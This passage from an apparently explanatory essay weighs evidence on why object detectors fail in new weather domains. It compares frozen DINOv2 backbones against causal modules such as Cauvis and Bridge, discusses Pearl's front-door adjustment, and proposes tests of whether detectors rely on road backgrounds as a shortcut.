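| DINOv2 with Cauvis | 72.2 | 52.3 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 44.1 |

DINOv2 alone tripled the score on rainy nights. Averaged over the four new domains, it added 24.2 points and Cauvis added another 1.9.

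The detector with DINOv2 was trained on the same sunny images, which contained the same links between cars, roads and colours, and its other layers still learned by gradient descent. If those links were the main reason for the failure at night, a new backbone should not have helped this much. The ordinary detector more likely failed because its backbone extracted poor features from dark, wet scenes.

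Tests on damaged images support this. The researchers added 15 kinds of severe damage, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, to Cityscapes photographs, leaving every object in its place. DINOv2 raised Faster R-CNN's score only slightly on the undamaged photographs, from 42.2 to 44.0, but nearly doubled its average score on the damaged ones, from 15.4 to 29.3. Under one kind of blur, which changes neither the scene nor the general colour of a vehicle, Faster R-CNN scored 33.9 with DINOv2 and 17.2 without it.

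Simplicity bias can partly account for these results. If DINOv2 already represents the shape of a car clearly, the remaining layers may be able to use shape as easily as the road, and the road would no longer keep the detector from learning shape. The simplicity of a feature would then depend on the backbone as well as the images. But this implies that the remedy is better features rather than a different way of training on the detection data.

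The comparison also changes several things at once. DINOv2 is larger than the ordinary backbone, has a different architecture, stays frozen, and was trained on 142 million images. If those images included streets in fog or at night, the new domains were not entirely new to the detector.

General accuracy is not the whole explanation, though. In the same paper, a transformer detector with a frozen DINOv2 backbone scored 71.2 on sunny images, and one with the frozen backbone of Segment Anything scored 69.7. On rainy nights, the scores were 42.6 and 28.8. Detectors trained on the same labelled images can therefore perform almost equally well in their training conditions but very differently on rainy nights, depending on the backbone.

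### What causal modules add to a strong backbone

With Faster R-CNN, Cauvis slightly lowered the score on the training domain and raised the scores on the new domains, which is consistent with removing a small shortcut. With the transformer detector, it raised the training-domain score from 66.9 to 73.7 and the average on the new domains from 51.1 to 57.5. Because these two gains are similar, they look like a general improvement.

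Even this gain may be overstated. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same detector without Cauvis scores 71.2 on its training domain instead of 66.9. With that baseline, Cauvis raises the average over all five domains by 3.2 points, to 60.7. Other methods of adapting a frozen DINOv2, which are not presented as separating causal features from spurious ones, reach up to 59.7.

Removing parts of Cauvis also has less effect than its theory suggests. Its frequency mask is supposed to pick out the causal contours of objects, but removing it lowered the average only from 60.7 to 60.5. Removing the whole frequency step lowered it to 59.8.

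In *Bridge*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a different module to frozen backbones. They argue that a strong backbone does not prevent spurious correlations. In their example, a detector with a frozen DINOv2 backbone, trained on about 3,000 Cityscapes images, gave a bicycle near a pedestrian the labels "rider" with 57% confidence and "person" with 20%. They attribute this to bicycles and people often appearing together. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by erasing the pedestrian from the image.

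Their module follows Pearl's front-door adjustment, which can estimate the effect of an intervention without measuring the confounder:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_m P(m | X) Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′)

Here m is a mediator, meaning that X affects Y only through m. The confounder may affect m only through X. The formula averages the effect of each m on Y over all inputs x′, then weights it by how likely that m is for the actual input.

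In Bridge, m is a convolution of the image's own features, so any information about the road can pass straight into m. A convolution also always gives the same m for the same input, so the data never contain the other combinations of x′ and m that the formula requires. Finally, the module approximates the averages by projecting the current image's features onto a small set of learned directions, rather than computing them over the dataset. This compression may well remove noise and improve accuracy, but it would keep the road if the road was one of the main patterns in the training images.

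Hong and colleagues report gains from Bridge on five benchmarks. If they list the gains in the same order as the benchmarks, Bridge adds 1.8 points to frozen backbones on the five-weather street images and beats the best earlier method by 0.4. The 1.8-point gain is close to the 1.9 points that Cauvis adds to Faster R-CNN, and much smaller than the gain from the backbone itself.

### Testing reliance on the shortcut

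A detector can become more accurate in fog while relying more on the background. Son and colleagues suggested that this happened to one trained partly on foggy images.

A researcher could test a method better by training the same detector with and without it, then showing both versions the same cars on roads and on lawns. The two versions should have similar accuracy on images like the training data, which the researcher could arrange, for example, by stopping the better one's training earlier. If the method removes the shortcut, moving the cars from roads to lawns should cause fewer additional misses in the version trained with it.

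For G-NAS, comparing raw logits would be misleading because the G-loss makes all logits smaller. Suppose a clearly visible car contributes 6 to the logit for "car" and the road contributes 3. If the G-loss shrinks both to a tenth, moving the car to a lawn lowers the logit by 0.3 instead of 3, but the road still provides a third of the total. Comparing the road's share of the logit avoids this problem, as does checking whether cars on lawns still rank below false detections on roads.

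The earlier test with cars on plain grey backgrounds would also help show whether the G-loss works by countering starvation. If it does, a detector trained with the G-loss should recognise these cars better than one trained without it. If the G-loss detector recognises them no better but loses less accuracy when cars appear on lawns, the method has made the detector rely less on the road without teaching it more about cars.
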